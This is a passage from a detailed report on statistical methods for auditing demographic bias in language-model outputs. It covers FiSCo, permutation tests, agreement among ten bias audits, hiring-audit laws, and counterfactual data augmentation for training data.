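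A second check tested how well FiSCo compares groups. GPT-4o wrote three sets of ten answers to each question, two for the same invented person and one for a different person, and FiSCo had to identify which sets were for the same person. Its accuracy was 70%, compared with 50% for guessing and 67% for the best rival method, which was based on overlapping phrases. On the gender questions, a plain cosine between embeddings did better than FiSCo, at 73% against 70%. The check was also easier than detecting a subtle gender bias, because the invented people could differ in more than gender. In one case the woman was a recent graduate and the man had more than ten years of work experience, so the advice given to them ought to differ.

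FiSCo's errors in this check are more worrying. It wrongly reported a difference between two sets written for the same person in 37% of gender cases, 33% of age cases and 34% of race cases. A test with a 0.05 threshold should do so in about 5% of cases.

### Results for nine models

The table shows the percentage of questions on which FiSCo found a significant difference between groups.

| Model | Age | Gender | Race |
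|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic | 17 | 26 | 19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19 | 32 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 13 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 21 | 28 | 37 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 15 | 26 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13 | 20 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22 | 17 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13 | 5 | 10 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that racial bias is the most prominent kind and that larger models are generally less biased. The evidence for the first conclusion is weak, since the averages across models are 20.7% for race and 20.1% for gender. The second has clear exceptions, since the larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one on both age and race. With 82 questions, a 20% rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is larger than many of the gaps between models. All nine models are several generations old.

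Only one of the 27 figures is higher than the false-alarm rate for the same attribute in the earlier check. That rate can't apply to every model, because Claude 3 Sonnet was flagged on just 5% of gender questions, about what chance would produce. But it's unclear how many of the other flags are false without comparisons in which both groups have the same kind of names.

The models ran at a temperature of 0, at which a model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. Answers within a group therefore differed mainly because the names and other personal details differed. The figures reflect variation across people more than the random variation a user would see by asking the same question twice.

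### Twenty answers and 190 scores

Welch's test assumes that the scores are independent, but FiSCo's aren't, because each answer appears in 19 of the 190 pairs. One unusual answer therefore changes 19 scores. In the calculation above, the test treats the data as about 186 independent pieces of information, although the model wrote only 20 answers.

The rent-or-buy model makes the error easy to calculate. Let two answers have a similarity of 1 if they give the same recommendation and 0 if they don't. Suppose seven of ten women and two of ten men are advised to rent. The recommendations match in 53 of the 90 within-group pairs (0.59) and 38 of the 100 between-group pairs (0.38). Welch's test gives t = −2.9 and a p-value of about 0.004.

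Yet if the model chose at random for everyone, the two groups' counts would differ by five or more about 4% of the time, so the reported p-value is roughly ten times too small. In this example, the test would flag about 4% of unbiased comparisons at a threshold of either 0.05 or 0.01. The error does little harm at 0.05, but at 0.01 it makes false positives about four times as common as they should be.

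So dependence between pairs is a flaw, but it probably doesn't explain why FiSCo flagged a third of the same-person comparisons. Another possible explanation is that the ten answers in a set were not independent of one another. For instance, if GPT-4o wrote all ten in one reply, they could share ideas that the next set lacked.

### Reshuffling the answers

A permutation test avoids the assumption of independent pairs, provided it reshuffles the right things. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, reshuffle whole answers. They point out that reshuffling the similarity scores would not be valid, because the scores are correlated. Their procedure works for any change to a prompt:

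1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding. Calculate the cosine for every pair of original answers, and for every pair with one original and one altered answer.
3. Measure how far apart these two sets of cosines are. The researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
4. Put all 2k answers together, label a random half "original" and the rest "altered", and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new labels. This requires no further answers from the model.
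5. Repeat step 4 many times and calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of reshuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of reshuffles)

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, so the p-value can never be zero, whereas the published WEAT formula can give zero.

The same reshuffling works with FiSCo's similarity scores. In the rent-or-buy example, there are 184,756 ways to divide the 20 answers into two groups of ten. In 12,892 of them, the groups differ at least as much as the real ones. The p-value is therefore 0.07, so the difference is not significant, although Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.004.

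If a study collects several answers for each name, the researcher should keep each name's answers together when reshuffling, because the answers given to "Emily" may resemble one another for reasons unrelated to gender. A study that asks many questions also needs a stricter significance threshold. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0006 for 82 questions. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 1,639 reshuffles.

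Rauba and colleagues tried their method on a medical question, telling each model to answer in a certain role. With GPT-4, none of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly, but the roles of comedian and reviewer for an AI conference did. The doctor role still had a distance of 0.22, compared with 0.32 for comedian. As with the distances between news articles, chance alone can produce a distance above zero, so a reader needs the p-value to interpret it.

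The result also depended on the embedding model. With OpenAI's embeddings, the researchers found no significant effect for any medical role in one set of results. With each of three other embedding models, all eight roles, including doctor, showed a significant effect. Reshuffling gives a valid p-value for the differences an embedding model captures, but it can't show which model captures the right ones. FiSCo similarly depends on the model that checks the claims. When the researchers replaced that model, the new similarity scores had rank correlations of only 0.50 to 0.57 with the old ones.

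### Differences that are not harms

A significant result means the answers differ detectably between the groups. Xu and colleagues call such a difference necessary but not sufficient for bias. Their test also doesn't identify which group a difference favours, as they note, so someone has to read the answers to find out.

Some differences between answers are justified. FiSCo's age prompts state the person's age, and good advice about saving for retirement should be different at 25 and at 60. Other differences are trivial. When the researchers asked about Abigail's prospects as a police officer, the answer referred to "Abigail" and "her background". Those words may make the answer's embedding differ from that of an answer about Matthew, as happened with the reference letters discussed earlier. Replacing names and pronouns with neutral placeholders before the comparison would remove this effect.

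A statistically significant difference isn't necessarily large either. In *Testing for Causal Fairness*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that rates men's photos as sensitive at 73% and women's at 73.5%. Few people would call that discrimination, but if the figures are the shares of photos labelled sensitive, the half-point gap would be significant in a test for exact equality with about 60,000 photos per group.

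Their remedy is closeness testing. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε in advance, and the test asks whether the distance D between the two groups' results is larger than that:

null hypothesis: D ≤ ε; alternative: D > ε

The test flags a difference only if it exceeds the tolerance by more than chance would explain. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the test doesn't flag a half-point gap, however many photos the researcher collects.

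Small samples also pass, which is a weakness. With 1,000 photos per group, the test would flag only observed gaps above about 5.3 points, so a gap of 4 points would pass even though it is twice the tolerance. Passing is therefore not evidence that the groups receive similar treatment. By contrast, the equivalence test in the Chilean surname study declares two results close only when the data rule out a larger difference. Neither test would reach a firm conclusion about a 4-point gap in a sample this size, which seems right.

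Choosing the tolerance is a judgement about fairness. Fu and colleagues suggest that a 5% gap between men's and women's pass rates might be acceptable in ordinary recruitment but not when a language model produces it. For racial bias they recommend a tolerance of zero, which brings back the problem of tiny differences in large samples.

### A paraphrase as a control

Even a large and significant difference might have little to do with the group, because small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. A researcher therefore needs a control, such as a paraphrase that keeps the same name but replaces "Can you suggest what I should do?" with "What would you advise?" If the paraphrase changes the answers as much as replacing John with Mary does, the effect of the name is no larger than the model's general sensitivity to wording.

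A second control replaces John with Paul, which changes the name but not the gender. A difference between male and female names is better evidence of gender bias if it is larger than the differences in both controls, appears across many names, and persists when the question is reworded. *Bias Beyond English* (2023), a study of sentiment analysis in four languages, recommends testing several paraphrases of each template because results from a single template can be brittle.

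Rauba and colleagues used a related design with questions about heart disease. They made control changes that should not affect the medical advice, such as a different patient name, and target changes that should, such as a cholesterol level that put the patient in another risk category. The target changes show whether a test can detect anything at all. When they set the threshold so that 5% of control changes raised a false alarm, the test detected between 2% and 23% of the target changes, depending on the model.

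Either the models largely ignored medically relevant facts or the test often failed to detect their effect. In both cases, finding no significant effect of a name would be weak evidence of equal treatment. Long prompts make detection harder still. In the experiment with roles, no role had a significant effect once the prompt reached 800 tokens.

### What a name signals

A first name can suggest several things about a person. FiSCo's list of white men's names includes "Todd" and "Scott", which were most popular in the United States decades ago, alongside "Logan" and "Hunter", which suggest someone younger. Its Black women's names include "Latonya" and "Lakisha", which may suggest a certain age and social class as well as race. If a model gives Lakisha different career advice from Molly, the test can't show which of these caused the difference.

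The other lists are more mixed. The Asian names include "Haruto", "Aarav", "Min-jun" and "Siti", which come from different countries, and most of the ten are men's names. Comparing them with a gender-balanced list of white names would confuse race with gender, and perhaps with being an immigrant. "Mohammed" and "Fatima", on the Middle Eastern and North African list, also suggest a religion. Averaging results across such different names can also hide effects, for example if a model treats Japanese and Indonesian names in opposite ways.

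Researchers can reduce the confusion by matching the name lists for gender, typical age and popularity, and by stating the person's education and income in the prompt. Explicit labels such as "a Black woman" are clearer, but users rarely introduce themselves that way, and a model may detect that the prompt is a test of bias. Labels can also have a much stronger effect than names, as they did in the Falcon poverty scores.

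### User names in ChatGPT

In 2024 OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT answers users differently depending on their names. The company used the term "first-person fairness" for fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to people mentioned in the conversation. ChatGPT can draw on a user's name, so the name could influence its answers even to questions that have nothing to do with gender or race.

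OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* tested six language models on 66 tasks in nine domains, using names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. It compared several ways of measuring bias and found subtle but systematic differences between groups. The study was far broader than most academic tests of names but shared some of their limits. The conversations were mainly in English, the names were common American ones, and the study left out people who are neither men nor women. OpenAI also noted that many users don't share their names and that other information about a user probably affects the answers.

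The models in that study are out of date, but the test is still in use. First-person fairness is the only bias evaluation in the safety report for a much later model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*.

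## Ten bias audits run on the same ten models

Most of the studies above used their own sets of models and their own measures of bias, so they can't show whether two tests would rank the same model as most biased. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of model output on the same ten models. Most of the tests found gender bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, much as earlier researchers had found for internal measures. The tests also disagreed about whether the models favoured men or women.

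### Ten tests on one scale

Four of the ten models were from the United States (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick), five were from China (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, MiMo V2.5 and Kimi K2), and one was from Europe (Mistral Large). The gender tests used 268 questions and prompts about 40 occupations, with 12 to 40 in each test. The researchers sent each question and prompt three times at temperature 0, mainly to confirm that the answers were stable.

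They then converted the replies to a common score, which is positive when a reply favours men or fits a stereotype and negative when it favours women. The table gives each test's average score across models and its reliability (explained below).

| Test | What the model does | Average score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Answers a question about people when the text doesn't contain the answer | Near 0 | None |
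| BiasAsker | Answers questions that compare two groups | Near 0 | 0.39 |
| Marked Personas | Describes an invented person | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| OpinionQA | Answers an opinion survey about work | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with statements and their mirror images | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| Reference Letters | Writes letters, scored by counting agentic and communal words | −0.04 | None |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes a yes-or-no decision about a person whose name and gender vary | 0.00 | None |
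| BOLD | Writes freely, scored for sentiment | −0.04 | None |
| WinoBias | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Hiring | Chooses between two equal candidates | −0.37 | 0.56 |

Guey and colleagues rebuilt the tests from published descriptions instead of running the original code, and they haven't yet checked their versions against published scores. Their versions of Reference Letters and BOLD also use simple word lists in place of the original classifiers, so poor results for these two may be weak evidence about the original tests. BiasLab is the researchers' own test, and they wrote the hiring test for this study.

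The common score combines gender preference with stereotyping, and the two can conflict. Choosing a woman as a nurse, for example, favours women but also fits a stereotype. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that WinoBias bases its stereotypes on which gender held most of the jobs in each occupation in 2017 US labour statistics. A positive WinoBias score therefore does not necessarily mean a preference for men.

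### Saturated tests and the detection of bias

BBQ and BiasAsker could hardly distinguish the models because nearly all of them gave neutral answers. Researchers call such a test saturated. On BiasAsker, the median model answered "equal" 98% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception at 45%.

A near-perfect BBQ score is less informative than it once was. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google and Anthropic both presented lower BBQ scores as evidence of reduced bias. But the ten models here scored about zero on BBQ and still averaged 0.57 on Marked Personas. This supports the argument of Le Jeune and colleagues that asking a model directly about a stereotype doesn't show what it will write unprompted. How closely BBQ scores cluster also depends on which models are tested. When Guey and colleagues added weaker ones, differences between models accounted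 for 10.8% of the variation in scores, up from 0.5%.

Guey and colleagues report that the other eight tests all detected gender bias, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. That criterion is too easy to meet because they took the absolute value of each model's average score before averaging across models. Random errors therefore add up, as they did in the distances between news articles. Discrim-Eval met the criterion with a score of 0.04, although its signed scores averaged 0.00.

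The direction of the scores is better evidence. When the researchers resampled the questions, the average kept its sign at least 95% of the time for Marked Personas, OpinionQA, BiasLab, WinoBias and Hiring. BOLD kept its sign 90% of the time, but its score was tiny. Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval kept theirs only about half the time, as they would by chance. So only the first five of the eight tests give good evidence of gender bias.

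### Reliability and agreement

A test can show that models are biased on average and still be too noisy to rank them. To measure split-half reliability, a researcher divides the questions into two halves, scores every model on each half and calculates the correlation r between the two sets of scores. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the result:

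reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

The two halves of WinoBias had a correlation of 0.40, which gives the full test a reliability of 0.80/1.40 = 0.57. Only WinoBias and Hiring had reliabilities above 0.5. Four tests had negative values, meaning their two halves tended to rank the models in opposite orders, so these tests provide no usable ranking. BiasAsker's 0.39 came almost entirely from Gemini's unusual score.

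A longer test would be more reliable. To raise reliability from r to a target t, the number of questions must grow by a factor of:

k = t(1 − r) / [r(1 − t)]

For a target reliability of 0.8, this gives about 38 questions for Hiring instead of 12, 248 for Marked Personas instead of 40, and 1,000 for BiasLab instead of 32. These figures are rough because the reliability estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Hiring runs from −0.54 to 0.97.

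To compare the rankings, Guey and colleagues used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Each test ranks the models by the size of their bias, whatever its direction, and the researcher adds up each model's ranks:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of tests, n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared distances of the rank totals from their average. Excluding the two saturated tests, and Claude because it refused the hiring test, gives m = 8 and n = 9. If all the tests ranked the models identically, the totals would run from 8 to 72. The published scores give totals from 31 for GPT-5.2 to 47 for Gemini, with an average of 40. The squared distances add up to 270, so W is 12 × 270/(64 × 720), or 0.07.

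Random rankings gave an average W of 0.12, and 83% of them agreed with each other at least as well as the real rankings did (p = 0.83). Mistral Large, for example, had the largest bias of any model on four of the tests, including a score of 0.83 on WinoBias, but exactly zero on the hiring test. Other ways of scoring the replies gave no significant agreement between the tests either.

W would have been significant above 0.23, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only about 0.12 between pairs of tests. But noise in the tests makes even that hard to reach. Even if Marked Personas and BiasLab measured exactly the same thing, the formula for reliability and correlation given earlier puts their expected correlation at only √(0.39 × 0.11), or 0.21. Most other pairs would have a lower expected correlation. The lack of agreement alone therefore doesn't show that the tests measure different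 kinds of bias.

### Six weaker models as a control

The tests might be unreliable because the ten models are too similar to rank. To check, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, three small Llama models, Qwen 2.5 7B and MythoMax L2 13B. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. This suggests that similarity among the original models was partly responsible for the low reliability.

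The rankings still didn't agree. W was 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone, and neither value was significant. The weaker models scored as more biased overall on only two of the six tests used in this comparison. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things, since agreement didn't improve when reliability did.

The control supports this conclusion less than the researchers suggest, because most of the tests remained unreliable. The reliability of BiasLab and OpinionQA improved but was still poor, and that of Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval stayed negative. Six tests like these could all measure the same bias and still rank the models quite differently. The researchers didn't run WinoBias or Hiring, their two most reliable tests, on the weaker models. A more convincing control would use longer versions of those two.

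### Free text and forced choices

The direction of the bias differs between tests, which is stronger evidence that they measure different things. The models leaned towards male stereotypes when they described invented people (0.57) and interpreted pronouns (0.27). When they had to choose between a man and a woman for a job, they chose the woman about 68% of the time, a score of −0.37. Random noise in the questions is unlikely to produce such consistent differences in opposite directions.

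In the hiring test, six of the nine models clearly favoured women, while DeepSeek, MiMo and Mistral Large were close to neutral. By contrast, the older models that Bai and colleagues tested tended to follow stereotypes when they divided roles between two people. Guey and colleagues attribute the lean towards women to the way developers train newer models, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

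The researchers' explanation by format only partly fits the results. In both BiasLab and OpinionQA, models respond to statements or opinions, yet the scores have opposite signs. In Discrim-Eval, models make decisions, and the scores lean neither way. The two tests that lean towards women are the two that the researchers created, so other teams should repeat this result before anyone relies on it.

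The gap between tests was wider for social class. The researchers used the eight tests that don't depend on gendered language to compare candidates from elite and working-class backgrounds. In the hiring test, the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions, a score of −0.96. The BiasLab score was −0.90. The personas that the same models wrote were still mildly stereotyped, with a score of 0.30.

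The 278 decisions include repeats of the same questions, so they are weaker evidence than 278 separate cases would be. There may also be a reason for the preference, since a recruiter might be more impressed by someone who reached the same qualifications from a poorer background. A useful follow-up would vary the qualifications to measure how much better an elite candidate must be to get the job. The Chilean study found almost no effect of elite surnames when models scored detailed applications separately, so the preference may depend on comparing candidates directly with little other information.

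The rankings for class agreed no better than those for gender (W = 0.10, p = 0.82). For age, they at first agreed slightly more than expected by chance (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but the agreement was no longer significant after the least informative tests were removed. The split by format also did not hold for age. The hiring test favoured younger candidates, while BiasLab favoured older people.

Averaging the scores can hide bias because the tests point in opposite directions. Kimi K2's eight gender scores average −0.01, which looks neutral, but they include 0.50 for personas and −0.66 for hiring. Guey and colleagues compared American and Chinese models using averages like this and found almost identical results, 0.03 and 0.02. That comparison shows only that the two groups' biases cancel out to a similar degree.

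### Refusals

Claude Sonnet 4 declined every question in the gender hiring test, on the grounds that names alone were not enough for a decision. Declining is arguably the right answer, but it leaves Claude without a score on the test. Guey and colleagues left Claude out of the rankings because counting its refusals as zero bias would have rewarded it for not answering. They suggest that future audits report refusals separately from the bias score.

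Refusals also varied with the subject. GPT-5.2 and Claude refused to choose between job candidates of different ages, but Claude refused only 8% of the questions about class.

A model can also refuse prompts about one group more often than prompts about another. In one test of occupations in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all the prompts about white people but only around half of those about Black and Asian people, which made the occupations hard to compare. An audit should therefore report refusals for each group, also because an unequal rate is itself a difference in treatment.

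### Short tests and longer text

Lum and colleagues found little sign, in older models, that one test of free text predicts another, as it should if format explained most of the disagreement. Their short test gives a model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and compares the probabilities of 11 male and 11 female next words. They compared its results with those from three longer writing tasks: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, profiles of invented users of a product, and practice passages for English learners.

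The tests covered 40 occupations, half of them mostly male and half mostly female. For each longer task, the models wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation, and the researchers classified each text by its pronouns. They then calculated three scores:

neutrality = average of |male share − female share|

skew = average of (male share − female share)

stereotype = average of (stereotypical share − counter-stereotypical share)

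Even on one task, the choice of formula can decide whether a model looks biased. If a model makes 90% of plumbers men and 90% of nurses women, its neutrality score is 0.8, where 0 would be perfect balance, and its stereotype score is also 0.8. Its skew is zero because the two occupations cancel out.

The table shows the rank correlation between the short test and each longer task.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
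|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English practice | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average rank correlation is 0.12. The model that was least biased on the short test was not the least biased on any of the nine scores from longer text. These comparisons cover only seven models (three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM), because the researchers couldn't obtain next-word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the data can't rule out a moderate link. But they give no good reason to use the short test to choose a model for writing stories.

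Results on the longer tasks didn't predict one another either. Across all nine models, their average correlations were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18, although all three tasks involved free text about the same occupations, so format can't be the whole explanation. Lum and colleagues recommend testing a model on the task it will perform, and warn that even their longer tasks haven't been validated for practical decisions.

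### Audits required by law

Guey and colleagues argue that their results show limits to what regulators can learn from bias audits, and cite New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023, and the EU AI Act. The New York law requires employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs in the city to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates (Langley 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

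These audits differ from all ten tests above. They are disparate impact studies that cover only race and gender, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). A disparate impact study compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. Disagreement between BBQ and WinoBias doesn't make that ratio wrong. But the ratio depends on who applied as well as on the tool, so two employers could get different ratios from identical software. This is a separate reason not to rank products by their published audits. The required audits would also miss a preference based on class, and the hiring test found one of the study's largest effects for class.

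DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city's consumer and worker protection department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department has since gained staff and money, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

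The EU AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk, but the main duties for such systems don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists employment screening among the systems affected and says the delay allows time to finish technical standards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also extend the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias. This could make it easier to test software on real applicants.

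Those standards could require auditors to test the task the software performs, use enough questions and report refusals. The choice of task matters most. The same models showed no average preference for either gender in Discrim-Eval's yes-or-no decisions, but a clear preference for women in the hiring test. A company whose software scores applications one at a time would learn little from the hiring test.

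## Swapping demographic words in the training text

If a model learns its associations from text, a developer can try to change them by changing the text. The most common method is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds copies of the training texts with the demographic words swapped. CDA is good at evening out how often men and women appear in a corpus. Its effect on the model is less certain, and it is little help with class bias.

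### The basic procedure

CDA for gender has five steps:

1. List pairs of words that differ in gender, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother".
2. Find every listed word in each training text.
3. Swap all of them together, so that "he lost his keys" becomes "she lost her keys" and not "she lost his keys".
4. Add the changed copy to the corpus and keep the original. If the text has a label, such as the correct answer to a question, give the copy the same label.
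5. Train the model on the enlarged corpus.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, named the method and defined it as:

augmented corpus = D ∪ {(c(x), y) for every (x, y) in D}

Here D is the original corpus, x is a text, y is its label and c is the swap. The swapped text keeps the label y, which trains the model to give the same answer to both versions.

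### Balancing 10,000 texts about surgeons

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 texts, each about one surgeon. In 8,000 the surgeon is a man and in 2,000 a woman. A developer could balance the corpus in three ways.

| Method | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Add 6,000 texts about women | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Add a swapped copy of every text | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
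| Swap each text with probability one half | about 5,000 | about 5,000 | 10,000 |

All three methods give equal shares, but the resulting texts can differ in content. Suppose 40% of the men's texts praise the surgeon's skill and only 20% of the women's do. After adding swapped copies, 3,600 of each gender's 10,000 texts, or 36%, include this praise. Random swapping gives about the same percentage. But if the 6,000 added texts resemble the existing ones about women, the gap between 40% and 20% remains.

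Equal shares are only one possible reference distribution. To make 30% of the surgeons women, the developer could swap each text with a probability of one in six, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.3. That would leave about half of the gap in praise.

### The first experiments, 2018 and 2019

A word list alone isn't enough to swap "her", which corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" and to "his" in "her keys". Lu and colleagues used part-of-speech tags to tell the two apart. They also did not swap a gendered word when it referred to a named person, so that Queen Elizabeth did not become King Elizabeth.

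They tested CDA on two coreference programs, using 20 template sentences such as "The doctor ran because he was late". The bias score for an occupation was the average difference between the program's scores for "he" and "she", and the overall score was the average of the absolute values across occupations. CDA reduced the overall score from 3.00 to 1.03 in one program and from 2.95 to 0.93 in the other. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points.

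Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, found two problems with this version. Copying every text gives the corpus unnatural statistics, because almost every word then occurs an even number of times. Leaving the pronouns for named people unchanged can also strengthen a stereotype. If a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and calls him "he", the copy does the same, so the corpus links "he" with "executive" twice.

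They addressed the first problem with counterfactual data substitution, which applies the swaps to each document with probability one half (last row of the table). For the second, they used US birth records to pair 2,500 men's names with 2,500 women's names. The program matched names on both frequency and how strongly each name indicates gender. Otherwise it might pair "James" with the much rarer "Sybil", or "John" with "Taylor", which both men and women use.

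The researchers trained word2vec vectors on the altered text and repeated Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test, which had shown that removing a gender direction leaves most of the stereotype in place. When the swaps included names, the match between the clusters and the words' original gender lean fell by 58% for a collection of news articles and 39% for Wikipedia. However, a classifier could still recover the original lean of 88.9% of the Wikipedia words.

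### Separate words for swapping and testing

A test that uses the swapped words can show no bias even if most of the bias remains. In the example above, "surgeon" occurs as often with "he" as with "she" after CDA, so any bias score based on those counts is zero. But suppose 1,000 of the original male surgeons are called John, 100 of the female ones are called Mary, and the swap list contains no names. Copying the text raises these counts to 2,000 and 200, so John is still ten times as common as Mary.

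Hall Maudslay and colleagues' WEAT results show this. Their mathematics and science tests represent gender with words on the ordinary swap list, such as "he" and "sister", while their career test uses first names, which are not on the list. The table gives effect sizes for the vectors trained on news.

| Training text | Mathematics / arts | Science / arts | Career / family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.74 |
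| CDA without names | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.79 |
| Random substitution with names | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.45 |

CDA without names halved the mathematics score but didn't reduce the career score, which fell only when the researchers swapped names too. On Wikipedia, CDA without names hardly helped even when the lists overlapped. The mathematics score fell from 1.64 to 1.58, and the science score rose from 1.51 to 1.66.

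The same overlap affects Lu and colleagues' experiment with a small language model. The model's bias score fell from 0.054 to 0.029 with the careful swap and to 0.008 with a naive one that ignored grammar and references to named people. The naive swap probably did better because the researchers had also used it to write the test sentences. They acknowledged that it should be expected to remove the measured bias completely.

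A developer can avoid this problem by reserving some names for the test and not swapping words in any text that contains them. If the model then treats the reserved names more equally, it has learned something that applies beyond the swapped names. Testing the model on its actual task, such as writing reference letters, is even better.

### Grammatical gender

Swapping is harder in languages where other words must agree with a noun's gender. In Spanish, changing a male German engineer to a female one means changing four words, from "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" to "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, automated this with a program that analyses the sentence's grammar, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must agree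 with it and generates the new forms. It produced the correct form for 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew.

The researchers trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages. They measured stereotyping as the log of the ratio between the probabilities of a masculine phrase and its feminine counterpart. Their method reduced this measure by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

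Their published example shows what naive swapping does to grammar. In the original Spanish model, "El ingeniero bueno" ("the good engineer") was about 41 times as probable as "La ingeniera buena". The new method reduced the ratio to about 7. Naive swapping left it at about 47, and made the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" twice as probable as the correct masculine phrase. (The paper gives naive swapping a stereotyping score of 6.2 for this example, but the probabilities in the same table give 3.8, close to the original 3.7.)

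The program also could not detect when two nouns referred to the same person. If it changed "engineer" in "he is an engineer and a writer", it might leave "writer" masculine.

### PANDA and FairBERTa

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, replaced the word list with a model that rewrites whole passages. Its training data, PANDA, contains 98,583 passages paired with rewritten versions produced by 524 crowd workers. The passages came from books, Wikipedia and standard language tests. About 70% of the rewrites changed gender (man, woman, or non-binary or unspecified), 15% changed race or ethnicity (six US census categories), 15% changed age, and none changed class.

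The rewriting model receives a passage, a word to change and a target group. For the sentence "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek", it correctly wrote "his friends cheek", while one rule-based program wrote "him friends cheek" and another changed nothing. The model scored 86.7 on BLEU, which measures phrase overlap with human rewrites, while the rule-based programs scored 80.6 and 72.3. It still made mistakes that a simple rule could have prevented, such as writing "A" before "Asian".

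The researchers then rewrote the training corpus of RoBERTa, a 2019 model similar to BERT, and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. They did this with both the full 160 gigabytes of text and a 16-gigabyte subset. In each passage, the program chose one demographic word and one new group at random. The rewritten passage replaced the original, so the corpus stayed the same size.

This procedure doesn't necessarily produce equal shares, because the published algorithm always changes the chosen word to a different group. If gender were the only category, it would change the 8,000 men among the 10,000 surgeons to 4,000 women and 4,000 non-binary or unspecified people. It would change the 2,000 women to 1,000 men and 1,000 non-binary or unspecified people, leaving 1,000 men, 4,000 women and 5,000 others. Real passages often mention several people, and the program changes only one of them,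 so the actual shift was probably smaller.

The table compares FairBERTa with RoBERTa. The HolisticBias row gives the percentage of pairs of group descriptions that the model treats significantly differently. The WEAT and SEAT row gives the percentage of those tests with a significant result. The CrowS-Pairs row gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence. The ideal is 50 for CrowS-Pairs and zero for the other two. The last row is the average score on six language-understanding tests, where higher is better.

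| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, HolisticBias | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Race, HolisticBias | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| Age, HolisticBias | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
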